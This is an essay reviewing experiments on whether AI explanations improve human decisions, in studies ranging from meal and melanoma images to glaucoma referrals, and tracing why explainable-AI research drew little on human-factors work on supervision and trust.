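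Bansal and colleagues had expected better results from explanations that also argued for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. These explanations made people less inclined to follow doubtful advice but did not significantly improve their decisions. Explanations written or selected by a person didn't help significantly either, so poor explanations from LIME could not alone account for the lack of improvement.

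Marco Tulio Ribeiro, the lead inventor of LIME, worked on this study, and he does not fit the image of researchers as inmates who never check their work. He helped test his own method on a harder problem than the one he had designed it for, and helped publish a disappointing result.

### Why simplified tests can mislead

Accepting proxy studies, as Miller and colleagues do, assumes that a simplified test gives at least a rough idea of how well an explanation will work in practice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption with pictures of meals in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right three times out of four. It explained its judgements with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it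 had recognised.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation, a common proxy task. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The two experiments favoured different explanations.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal with the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanation most people preferred | Similar pictures (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
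| Which one most people trusted more | Similar pictures (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI's advice was wrong | Not applicable | 63% with pictures, 48% with lists |

A designer would have chosen the pictures based on the proxy task, but the lists based on what people said they liked after the real task, even though people with the lists accepted more of the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it and accept the advice when they are making a decision.

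Asking users to think aloud, a standard way to observe them, also affected the result. Most of the 11 people who did the real task this way again preferred the pictures, possibly because talking made them examine the explanations.

This experiment also gave some evidence that explanations help. People who saw them were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's advice. The advice-only group had just 19 people, and the statistical test seems to have treated every answer as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. But Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated both experiments.

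They acknowledged that realistic experiments are expensive and could slow innovation. Proxy tests remain useful for discarding methods that misrepresent the model, but are much less reliable for choosing between explanations that both look reasonable.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

These experiments are several years old. Most participants were online workers without special training, and none received explanations written by a large language model, which can give reasons in fluent prose. More recent trials have included both clinicians and such explanations.

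*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI advice worked about as well without explanations as with them. In the study, 87 optometrists decided which patients to refer for possible glaucoma. They were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with AI help, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Post-hoc explanations made them accept more of the AI's mistakes. An earlier version of the study, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), reports that participants worked faster when the advice came without explanations.

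Time matters a great deal in a busy clinic, and it is one of the outcomes human-factors researchers study. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026), published in the field's main journal, *Human Factors*, concerns how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, accuracy and opinions, and how the AI fits into their work.

In the largest of the recent medical studies, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a language model's explanation of the prediction.

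AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect of the written explanations depended on whether the AI was right:

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
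| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, although the overall differences between methods were not significant. People gained because they followed the AI more, and it was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would raise the average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, though few patients would agree.

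Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the condition in a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. This may reflect their expertise, since medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task. But without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. They seemed to gain less from written explanations than from predictions alone (17.7 points compared with 25.8), though this difference was not significant.

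Two experiments fit the same general picture. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when a language model explained its predictions, but much of the increase came on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. But the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If an AI is usually right, people can score better on appropriate reliance just by following it more often.

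Some results are more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), an eye-tracking study, reports a benefit in its title. If the benefit came from using dermatologists' own way of reasoning, it would support Miller and colleagues' advice to start from the people who receive the explanation. But a familiar format is not always enough. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* compared several formats in an experiment with 22 physicians. The physicians placed more trust in highlighted text, which resembled how they normally read, while decision trees were associated with less mental effort. The study detected no effect of format on accuracy, although with so few physicians it could easily have missed one.

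Haag (2026) combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. On average, people given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people given the advice without explanations. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average gain may be smaller than the published one.

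Short experiments may underestimate how much explanations help if people need time to learn from them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers should build human learning into their studies and test it directly. Participants in the Charles River team's last DARPA study did some of this learning with an experimenter's guidance.

### Whether human-factors research had predicted this

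Human-factors researchers had already warned about much of what these experiments found. Bainbridge had worried about supervisors who can judge only whether a result looks acceptable, and an explanation may simply make it look more acceptable. When data scientists relied on their tools too much or gave up on them, Kaur and colleagues called this "misuse" or "disuse", two words from the title of Parasuraman and Riley's paper. Wright's convoy experiment had shown the same mismatch between trust and good decisions that Buçinca and colleagues found with ingredient lists.

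The human-factors literature did not clearly predict that giving reasons would make people accept more wrong advice, and much of it suggested the opposite. Klein, Woods and their colleagues wanted agents to make their intentions obvious, and the fullest display in Mercado's experiment had helped students reject bad plans. A closer prediction came from psychological research, cited by Bansal and colleagues, showing that people tend to agree with someone who explains something to them, even if the explanation is wrong.

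The difference may lie in what people saw. Mercado's agent displayed information about the mission that students could use to check its plan. LIME's highlighted words, or a paragraph about a mole's irregular border, mostly support one answer. A confidence score did as well as explanations in Bansal's experiment, which may be relevant because Chen and colleagues' transparency model had included uncertainty from the beginning. No experiment described here directly compares the two kinds of display, so this remains a guess.

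XAI researchers who knew the human-factors work would have known to record separately what people did when the machine was wrong, to measure how long they took, and not to treat trust or satisfaction as a sign of success. They still would not have known in advance which explanations would help, but with those measures they could have discovered the problem several years earlier.

### What is left of the argument

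Some researchers study the inside of a neural network to learn how it works, with no plan to show the results to a loan officer or a pilot. Other researchers are the right audience for this work, so requiring a user study would make little sense. The work needs a different test, such as changing the part of the network thought to perform a function and checking whether the output changes as expected, because a plausible picture can fool researchers too, as the jump at age 38 fooled the data scientists. The inmates argument applies only once someone claims that the same picture will help a person do a job.

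For work that does make such a claim, the evidence supports the view that researchers' intuitions about what will help are unreliable, whoever the user is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Bansal both led teams that thought hard about users, and both teams made predictions that turned out wrong. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that researchers built explanations that served themselves at users' expense. The tools often failed people much like their makers, and they sometimes helped people who were quite different, including many of the participants in the melanoma study.

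The advice to rely on behavioural science also needs some care. Miller and colleagues drew mainly on research into how people give and judge explanations. This research found that people prefer simple explanations even to more probable ones, and Miller and colleagues suggested that simpler explanations might be more useful if the main goal was trust, because people are more likely to understand and accept them. A designer who followed this suggestion could easily produce something like the written explanations in the melanoma study, which people found convincing whether or not the AI was right. To avoid that, designers also need the research on when people should rely on a machine, which comes largely from human factors.

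## Causes of the separation

Most XAI researchers did not use existing research on when people should rely on machines, although it was in print long before XAI took off. There are at least six plausible causes: the kind of system XAI researchers studied, the papers their conferences rewarded, the collapse of expert systems, the audience for explanations, the way funders organised projects, and the conduct of human-factors researchers themselves. Several may have contributed, but each would make the gap appear in different places and at different times.

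### Single outputs and continuous processes

XAI researchers usually explained a single model output, while human-factors researchers usually studied a process that someone supervised for hours. Abdul and colleagues found that research on explaining machine learning had concentrated on classification, in which a model assigns an input to a category. Sado, Loo and Liew (2020) likewise wrote in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* that most XAI studies concerned data-driven systems and that research on robots and other goal-driven agents was lacking.

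This may explain why XAI researchers paid little attention to time pressure, but human factors was still relevant to their work. A loan officer who must accept or reject a score is in much the same position as the supervisor Bainbridge described, and Helldin and colleagues had already tested people who worked with an automated classifier.

If the type of system were the main cause of the separation, researchers working on explanations for robots and automated planners should have kept closer contact with human factors, because their systems act over time and often need someone to monitor them.

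Automated planning is the branch of AI that works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Its researchers held their own workshops on explanation in 2018 and 2019, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) surveys the area. One approach it cites is model reconciliation, in which the planner compares its model of the task with its estimate of the person's model, and explains a plan by correcting the differences that make the plan look wrong. For example, a survey drone might fly around a field instead of across it because its map shows a new power line. If the operator believes the direct route is clear, the explanation only needs to mention the power line.

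This approach starts from the operator's mental model, as a human-factors researcher might. But the survey cites a chapter on mental models from the 1988 *Handbook of Human-Computer Interaction*, which suggests that the idea reached planning research at least partly through HCI. The same handbook also had a chapter on supervisory control. One reference is weak evidence, though. A proper test would count the human-factors papers that planning researchers cite.

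The evidence from robotics is mixed. On Abdul and colleagues' map, work on robots that describe their actions in words is near work on recommender systems and context-aware devices, whose researchers regularly tested with users. But de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, found little sign of human factors at the 2024 meeting of Robotics: Science and Systems, a leading conference. About 9% of its 134 papers had "human" in the title and covered subjects such as remote operation, human intentions and collaboration with robots, yet the proceedings cited human-factors research "only very sparingly". De Winter and Eisma contrast this with the early 1990s, when Sheridan's work on supervisory control was more prominent in robotics.

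The researchers who reported a decline in contact with human factors did not publish a citation count, few of the papers they looked at were about explanation, and they were trying to show that human factors was losing influence. Conferences on human-robot interaction might give a different result. But if contact did decline, the type of system cannot be the main reason for the decline, because robots acted over time in both 1992 and 2024. Researchers who work on explaining robots and plans seem to have stayed closer to users than other XAI researchers did, but not clearly closer to human factors.

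### What conferences reward

Grudin (2009) notes in *AI and HCI* that most American computer science research is published at highly selective conferences rather than in journals. A researcher can score a new explanation method on a public dataset without involving anyone else, whereas an experiment with people requires participants, training and ethical approval. In DARPA's program, a local board reviewed each experiment, and a Defense Department office then reviewed both the plan and the board's findings.

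If these costs discourage tests with people, such tests should be rare where conferences don't insist on them and common where a funder requires and pays for them. Both seem to be true. User studies remained uncommon at the conferences Nauta and colleagues examined, while DARPA required experiments and its teams ran many. DARPA chose teams that had agreed to run experiments, so the difference may partly reflect that selection, but those teams showed that machine-learning groups could do this work when they had a reason to.

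So far, the argument about incentives relies on what conferences published. Their review scores could show whether including a user study helps or hurts a paper, but that evidence is missing. Incentives also can't explain why XAI researchers cited so little human-factors work, since reading Bainbridge, for example, doesn't require participants or ethics approval.

Publication requirements also shape human-factors research. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, describe doctoral projects that must produce about four journal articles in four or five years. Supervisors therefore favour one-hour simulator experiments, often with students as participants. Hundreds of such studies have tested how drivers respond when an automated car asks them to take over, typically with five to seven seconds' warning. Drivers of the partly automated cars then on the road often had about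 one second, or had to notice the problem themselves.

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, reject most of de Winter and Eisma's argument, but they agree that pressure to publish keeps many academics running laboratory studies with undergraduates. Researchers in both fields therefore had good reasons to keep writing the kind of paper their own colleagues accepted.

### What was lost with expert systems

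Jonathan Grudin, an HCI researcher who worked in several AI groups, was puzzled that the two fields had so little contact. His history shows that AI and human factors were closer in the 1980s. The American and British governments were major customers for AI products, and the people who had to use them rarely chose them. To increase the products' use, the governments paid for considerable research on the human factors of expert systems and speech recognition. The *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies* published both AI and human-factors work. Woods's article in *AI Magazine* and Roth's study of technicians date from the same period.

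Government funding for AI research then ran out. By the end of the 1980s, DARPA had spent $2 billion (in 2009 dollars) without getting the autonomous vehicle, pilot's assistant or battlefield management system that researchers had promised. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from between 4,000 and 5,000 in the late 1980s to under 2,000 in 1991, and support for graduate students dropped sharply. Many human-factors researchers took part in the first Intelligent User Interfaces conference in 1993, and Grudin attributes their participation to the earlier government funding. When the conference resumed in 1997, it had moved away from human factors and towards AI.

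Abdul and colleagues' citation map shows a gap between newer XAI research and the older work on explanation, as expected if this collapse broke the connection. The timing also fits, because the fields had contact at first and later lost it.

It is less clear why nobody restored the connection twenty years later. The old papers were still available, and some people remembered them. The 2017 workshop's reading list included a paper by Swartout, and Clancey joined the DARPA program. XAI researchers had a good reason to ignore the old techniques, since a neural network has no rules to translate into English. But Roth's finding that technicians did badly when they merely answered the machine's questions does not depend on the machine having rules. Researchers may have overlooked findings like this along with the techniques simply because both were in the same literature.

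### Applicants and operators

A person who is denied a loan wants to know whether the decision was fair and what would change it. Applicants don't supervise the model and cannot intervene while it runs, so research on cockpits is of little use to them.

Much of the interest in explanation came from concern for people in this position. Abdul and colleagues found that work on fairness and accountability dealt with discrimination, privacy and law, often in settings such as courts and public policy. They saw the emphasis moving from helping individual users trust a system to holding institutions responsible for it. The European Union's data-protection law, which they described as including a "right to explanation", gave this concern legal force.

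The EU's General Data Protection Regulation came too late to shape the earliest methods. It was adopted in April 2016, after the first version of LIME had been released, and did not apply until 2018. Researchers were already concerned about fairness, and had held workshops on fairness in machine learning since 2014.

If the intended audience were the deciding factor, XAI for professional users should have drawn more on human factors. DARPA's program fits, because it was aimed at analysts and operators and included human-factors specialists, but medicine fits poorly. Clinicians have to judge a model's advice much as operators do, and medicine was a common application of interpretable machine learning, yet researchers in that area appeared to validate their methods mainly on existing datasets. The audience explains why one large branch of XAI had little use for human factors, but not why the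 branches that served doctors and analysts neglected it.

### Advisers to technical projects

The way funders divide work can also keep fields apart. DARPA gave the psychology of explanation to a separate team, as Gunning and Aha describe. That team had more influence on how most developers tested their explanations than on what they built.

DARPA's arrangement may have prolonged the separation but can't have started it, because LIME and saliency maps already existed when the teams began work in 2017. Funding also seems to matter, since human-factors researchers in the 1980s worked on AI while governments paid them to and largely left after the money stopped. But two episodes are not much to generalise from, and many XAI researchers never had DARPA funding.

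Some researchers, like funders, give human science a secondary role. Wong, Schaeken and Vennekens want XAI researchers to work with psychologists, and in *On the importance of experimental psychology for explainable artificial intelligence* they offer human factors as an example of how well such cooperation can go. Yet they ask researchers to invite psychologists "to participate in model testing", by which point someone has usually decided what the model will explain and to whom.

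### The split between HCI and human factors

XAI researchers gradually took up HCI, which might have led them to human factors if HCI had stayed connected to that field. The Human Factors Society co-sponsored the first CHI conference in 1983 and supplied its program chair, but it did not sponsor the conference again. Most of the psychologists who moved into HCI had never learned the human-factors literature.

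Some of HCI's founders wanted to keep the field separate from human factors. In a 1983 book, Card, Moran and Newell wrote that a computer user "is not an operator" but someone who communicates with the machine. Two years later Newell and Card described classical human factors as having second-class status. Card later recalled changing the conference's call for papers in 1986 to emphasise computer science, because he feared that HCI would turn back into human factors.

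HCI researchers studied people who chose to use a computer and might give up if the first hour went badly, while human-factors researchers studied people whose jobs required the system. Grudin describes how this led to different methods, and *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* in Communications of the ACM describes what each field can now offer designers of AI. The table combines both accounts with Endsley and Sasangohar's description of where human factors is taught.

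| | Human-computer interaction | Human factors |
|---|---|---|
| Typical user | Someone who chooses the software, often a beginner | A trained person whose job requires the system |
| Typical system | Products that are coming into wide use | Aircraft, industrial plants and other safety-critical systems |
| Usual test | Small groups try the system, to reveal large problems | Participants train and then take part in controlled experiments, which can detect small differences |
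| University home | Computer science, and later information schools | Psychology, industrial engineering and other departments |
| Advice for AI | Show what the system can do, give feedback and explain its responses | Guard against lapses of attention, fading skills, difficult handovers and too much trust |

Where human factors sat within universities probably mattered a great deal. Many computer science departments hired human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers in the 1990s, so a machine learning researcher in 2016 might have had an HCI colleague in the same department, while human-factors researchers usually worked in another building. Endsley and Sasangohar say that students encounter human factors so rarely that they don't recognise the field later in their careers, and that journalists who report its findings often call it something else.

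When HCI researchers began to help with XAI, they drew on their own literature, which may be why Abdul and colleagues' map has no cluster for supervisory control. *Getting Back Together* (Iglar, Simkute and colleagues, 2024) later proposed that HCI and human factors work together on AI.

### The dispute over whether human factors is fading

In a 2024 article, De Winter and Eisma put much of the blame on human factors itself. They argue that the discipline uses weak concepts, has little effect on industry, runs unrealistic experiments, shares too little data and is being absorbed by other fields and large technology companies. They write that its researchers spent decades talking to one another and made too little effort to understand machine learning.

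They also complain that researchers repeat the same warning about automation with every new technology. An engineer who has heard it several times may stop listening, particularly if the product sells well. Their example is Tesla, which kept expanding its automated driving features despite years of criticism. Endsley and Sasangohar reply that there have been recalls and fatal accidents, and that the United States doesn't require the data needed for a fair comparison with manual driving. Engineers' indifference is evidence that the warnings had little influence, but not that the warnings were wrong.

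The generic wording also made older human-factors research harder to find and use. Someone searching for papers on "interpretability" or "black box" models would not easily find one on supervisory control. Even readers who find the older work must figure out how it applies to AI. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, for example, takes four lessons from aviation and explains separately what each means for AI. No one seems to have measured how many XAI researchers missed relevant papers because of the wording.

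De Winter and Eisma drew ten replies. Endsley and Sasangohar accuse them of cherry-picking, especially over situation awareness, the concept that Endsley did most to develop. Endsley and Sasangohar cite Endsley's own review, in which objective measures of situation awareness had an average correlation of 0.46 with performance. De Winter and Eisma prefer a different meta-analysis, which found a correlation of 0.26. The squares of these correlations imply that situation awareness would account for about 21% of the variation in performance on the higher figure and 7% on the lower. XAI researchers could reasonably have borrowed the concept in either case, though on the lower figure it would be a poor substitute for measuring performance directly.

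Endsley and Sasangohar also point out that aviation, medical devices and nuclear power have detailed human-factors guidance and regulators who make developers test their products before approval. Most developers of machine-learning models had no such regulator, and so had no outside pressure to learn about human factors, which may be another reason for the gap.

The critics and defenders disagree much less about AI. In a survey, 18 human-factors researchers and practitioners rated the field's impact at 4.95 out of 10 on average. One of them, Paul Salmon, called the field's failure to influence AI "arguably our most significant failure as a discipline". His reply to de Winter and Eisma, *As some things fade, others amplify* (2026), says that the field should be more relevant than ever but is not. Endsley and Sasangohar see human factors as evolving rather than fading, and mention the field's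 work on AI standards with the American standards agency NIST. But they agree that human factors should be more firmly part of AI's development.

People on both sides admit this, which is some evidence for it because the defenders had strong reasons to deny it. But these are insiders' accounts of their own field, and much of what they describe concerns the 2020s, when the separation was already well established. Around 2016, some human-factors researchers, including those who studied agent transparency, were already following XAI.

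Most radically, De Winter and Eisma suggest that developers may no longer need theories about users, because they can tune neural networks directly on clicks and stated preferences. The melanoma study gives a reason to doubt this, because a system tuned to please users could easily learn to write explanations that are just as persuasive when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

### How well the evidence supports each cause

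The table ranks the causes from best to least supported. It lists human-factors researchers' role as two separate causes because the evidence for their split from HCI is much stronger than the evidence that they neglected machine learning.

| Cause | What it helps explain | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split between HCI and human factors | Why contact with HCI did not lead to human factors | Conference history and university departments; participants' accounts of the motives | Nobody has measured its effect on XAI |
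| Publication incentives | Why XAI researchers ran few tests with people | Counts of user studies, and the change under DARPA | Does not explain the lack of citations |
| Decline of expert systems | Why earlier contact lapsed | Conference history and a citation map | Does not explain why contact failed to resume |
| Focus on single outputs | Why XAI researchers made little use of theories about supervision | Reviews of what XAI researchers studied | Robotics and planning do not clearly fit |
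| Advisory role for human science | Why specialists had little say in design | Records of DARPA's program | The program started too late to begin the separation |
| Focus on people affected by decisions | Why fairness research made little use of human factors | Topics of published papers | Explanations for clinicians also neglected it |
| Human factors' neglect of machine learning and its generic warnings | Why joint work was rare | Participants' testimony only | Some human-factors researchers followed XAI from the start |

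The order of these causes is a judgement, and the differences between the top three are small. The split between human factors and HCI comes first because it can explain why human factors in particular was left out. Publication incentives discouraged all research with people, including HCI, yet HCI still reached XAI sooner than human factors did.

Some of the better-supported causes also depend partly on testimony. Card gave his reasons for changing the call for papers from memory, and Grudin's explanation for who attended the 1993 conference is his interpretation. The claim that machine-learning reviewers undervalue user studies has only indirect support.

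### Why the psychology of explanation came first

The psychology of explanation was easier to find than human-factors research because its name matched what a researcher would search for to learn what makes a good explanation. Tim Miller, who had led the study of the 2017 reading list, also wrote a survey of the subject for AI researchers, which Wong and colleagues credit with turning XAI researchers' attention to social science. Miller drew a few clear conclusions, such as that people care more about causes than probabilities. The closest equivalent for human factors was probably the long review that Mueller and colleagues wrote for DARPA in 2019, but it covered many other fields too.

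HCI researchers had access to the same conferences and departments as AI researchers. Between 2016 and 2018 they organised workshops on human-centred machine learning, uncertainty and explainable systems at their own meetings. DARPA had also explicitly asked for HCI and psychology.

AI researchers could fit findings about explanation into their existing work more easily than findings about supervision. If people want to know why a drone aborted its landing instead of waiting, a programmer can write an algorithm that compares the two options and publish it as a new method. Planning researchers did much the same, and one of their early overviews of explainable planning used this kind of contrastive explanation as its main case. A finding about supervision may instead require designers to change how the drone flies, for example if operators need ten seconds to understand a warning and the drone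 gives them four.

The same preference appears even in an article written to bring aviation's lessons to AI. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* uses human factors to discuss attention, handovers, skills and trust, but for how an AI system should explain itself, it recommends methods from HCI and cites Miller.

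## Human-centered explainable AI and how much it reconnected

Since about 2019, some XAI researchers have started from the people who receive explanations instead of from the model, an approach they call human-centered XAI. Most came to it through HCI, some through the psychology of explanation, and a few through human factors. Their backgrounds affected whom they had in mind, since HCI researchers tend to picture a product's user and human-factors researchers tend to picture someone responsible for a running system.

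### Starting from users' questions

For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM about the AI products they worked on. Such designers have to find out what users need, learn from engineers what is possible, and design an interface that fits both. To give them something concrete to discuss, the researchers wrote a question bank, a list of questions users might ask about an AI system.

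"Questioning the AI" (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) started from existing algorithms, sorting XAI methods by what the user sees, such as a list of important inputs or a similar example, and noting which questions each could answer. Users might ask how the model works, why it gave this output, why it didn't give another, what would happen if an input changed, what would have to change to get a different output, or what could change without affecting it. These six types of question, plus questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance, made nine categories.

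The designers' interviews contained 170 user questions, and the bank covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 that applied only to particular products and sorted the remaining 24 into five new kinds of question.

A designer can use the bank to find out which questions matter to a product's users, then look up methods that answer them. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned this into a full procedure in which the same questions guide the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation. They tried it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

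The interviews showed why a list of weights may not be enough. Users of a supply-chain tool wanted to know why it predicted a late delivery because the reason determined what they did next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call might solve a smaller problem.

Some of the designers had reached conclusions familiar from human factors. One, who worked on medical imaging, talked about calibrating users' trust and telling them where the system fails. Another thought recommending treatments was "the wrong place to start", because doctors already know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around the decision. Woods had made a similar complaint about expert systems in 1985.

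Liao and her co-authors learned about users' needs from designers at one company, not from the users. Their question bank was also limited because they started from available algorithms. None of its nine categories covers what the system is currently doing or how long the user has to intervene, although they list time pressure as a factor in which explanations people need.

### Countering errors in reasoning

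In *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) complained that researchers gave little justification for choosing one type of explanation over another. They wanted designers to work out how users need to reason and which errors they are likely to make, then choose explanations that support that reasoning or counter those errors. Their examples come from medical diagnosis.

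| Bias | What goes wrong | What the system could show |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | A doctor judges a case by its resemblance to one condition and overlooks a better match | Typical patients with each diagnosis, and how this patient differs |
| Availability | A memorable diagnosis seems more common than it is | How often each diagnosis occurs |
| Anchoring | The doctor settles on an early idea | Evidence for several diagnoses, or what would have to differ for another to be right |
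| Confirmation | The doctor looks only for support for an existing idea | The patient's findings first, and the model's diagnosis afterwards |

The last suggestion reverses the usual design, which begins with the prediction and the model's confidence. One suggestion for reducing anchoring draws on Gary Klein's premortem, in which people imagine that their decision turned out badly and work out why. Klein came from cognitive engineering, so some of that field's thinking did reach XAI through an HCI paper.

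Wang and colleagues applied the framework to a diagnostic tool for intensive care, using a model trained on real patient records. They asked 14 clinicians to use it to diagnose one or two patients each while thinking aloud, in sessions of about half an hour. This was a design exercise without a comparison group, so it can't show that the tool reduced any bias. The researchers also did not address what happens when the model or its explanation is wrong, which is when these biases do the most harm.

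*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) calls theory-driven work of this kind "hugely promising" but still at an early stage. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is turning theories of behaviour into something designers and programmers can use.

### Asking who the explanation is for

In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) argue that XAI researchers tend to forget to ask who a system should be explainable to. An engineer working on a self-driving car, for example, may need a different explanation from a passenger. Ehsan and Riedl ask designers to examine the values they have unknowingly built into a system, to involve the people it affects, and to consider the organisation around it as well as the individual user.

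In their own modest case study, they trained an AI agent to play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. In the main phase, 60 people gave more than 2,000 spoken explanations of moves in the game, and a neural network learned from these to produce similar sentences for the agent's moves. The sentences express what a person might have said in the agent's place rather than report the agent's reasoning. The network can produce them fast enough to use during play.

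One version of the network used only the 7-by-7 area around the frog that the agent took into account, and another used the whole screen. Participants generally preferred the whole-screen version's more detailed explanations, which they said helped them form a stable picture of the agent's behaviour. But those explanations could mention things the agent had not considered. Someone who relied on them might expect the frog to allow for a distant truck that the agent could not detect.

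Ehsan and Riedl use "human factors" to mean users' impressions, such as their confidence in the agent and how human its explanations sound. They adopted the term but little of the discipline, whose researchers would also have tested whether people could predict the agent's next move.

Ehsan has also helped organise a series of CHI workshops on human-centered XAI. The 2025 workshop, announced in *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), covered civic participation, tests of language models, hallucinated explanations and audits. These topics concern citizens and regulators at least as much as operators.

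### Measures and a scorecard

The psychologists from the DARPA program contributed ways to judge explanations. They distinguish an explanation's goodness, which a researcher can assess with a checklist, from satisfaction, which only a user can report. They also count justified mistrust as a success. An operator who learns that a drone misjudges strong gusts should trust it less in those conditions, but a questionnaire that scores higher trust as better would record this as a failure.

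Mueller and colleagues cite human-factors experiments from the 1990s to support the distinction between trust and performance. In those experiments, Muir and Moray found that errors could reduce trust without affecting overall results. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes four classes of measure that match the psychologists': goodness, satisfaction, mental models and performance. Some human-factors findings about trust therefore entered XAI as part of a method for testing explanations.

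Klein, Hoffman and Mueller also wrote the Self-Explanation Scorecard for DARPA's program. It ranks what a system gives users to help them work out for themselves how it behaves. The table applies the scorecard's eight levels to the survey drone.

| Level | What the system provides | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation | An instruction to abort |
| 2. Features | The parts of the input that the AI used | LIME's weights |
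| 3. Successes | Cases it handled well | Recordings of correct aborts |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general account of how it works | A page in the manual about landing scores |
| 5. AI reasoning | The logic behind its choices | The rules or thresholds that led to the abort |
| 6. Failures | Its mistakes | A recording of an abort on a calm day |
| 7. Comparisons | Contrasts between cases | The calm-day abort beside one in real gusts |
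| 8. Diagnoses of failures | The reasons for its mistakes | A finding that the wind sensor had stuck |

The levels are ordered by the complexity of the reasoning they support. Mueller and colleagues expect higher levels to be generally more useful and think that features alone help little. They report that the scorecard helped developers see the strengths and weaknesses of their systems, but they don't describe an experiment comparing systems built with and without it.

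Its higher levels suit an operator preparing for the next mission, since nobody has time to study recordings of old failures in the four seconds before a landing. But the psychologists did consider timing. They cite a study of a simulated diagnosis system in which explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. They therefore advise developers to offer explanations when something surprises the user, rather than with every output.

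### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, whose survey had introduced many XAI researchers to the psychology of explanation, later questioned the usual practice of having an AI make a recommendation and then justifying it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposed that systems present evidence for and against the options and leave the choice to the person.

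The drone's display might then list the strong gusts and the possible obstacle as reasons against landing, and a nearly empty battery as a reason to land now. The operator could weigh these without first seeing the word "abort". This might make wrong advice less persuasive than it was in the melanoma study, where each written explanation supported a single answer.

Bansal's experiments give some reason for caution, since showing people arguments for both answers did not significantly improve their decisions. But the participants still saw the AI's recommendation, so the experiments did not test Miller's proposal directly. The proposal also requires more work from the user, which may be acceptable to a dermatologist but not to someone supervising several drones.

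After years of XAI research on explaining recommendations, Miller reached a design similar to the programs Woods had mentioned in 1985, which criticised a physician's plan. Mueller and colleagues cite later work on such programs, including a 1995 paper from a human-factors conference.

### From a task to an explanation

Sanneman and Shah borrow more directly from human factors. Their framework, SAFE-AI, begins with what a person has to decide, whereas Chen's agent transparency model begins with what an agent can report about itself. A designer would use it roughly as follows:

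1. List the person's goals, divide them into smaller goals, and identify the decisions that each requires. Endsley calls this goal-directed task analysis.
2. Work out what the person must know about the AI for each decision. Perception covers what the AI did or is doing, comprehension covers why, and projection covers what it will do next or would do in other circumstances.
3. Choose explanation methods that supply this information.
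4. Adjust the amount and timing to the person's workload, and add whatever they need to judge how far to trust the system.
5. Test whether people have taken in the information.

Sanneman and Shah illustrate this with a rover that looks for water on another planet. An engineer monitors its battery and a scientist monitors its search. Both need to know the rover's planned activities, but otherwise they need different information. A designer who begins with the model could easily give both people the same explanation.

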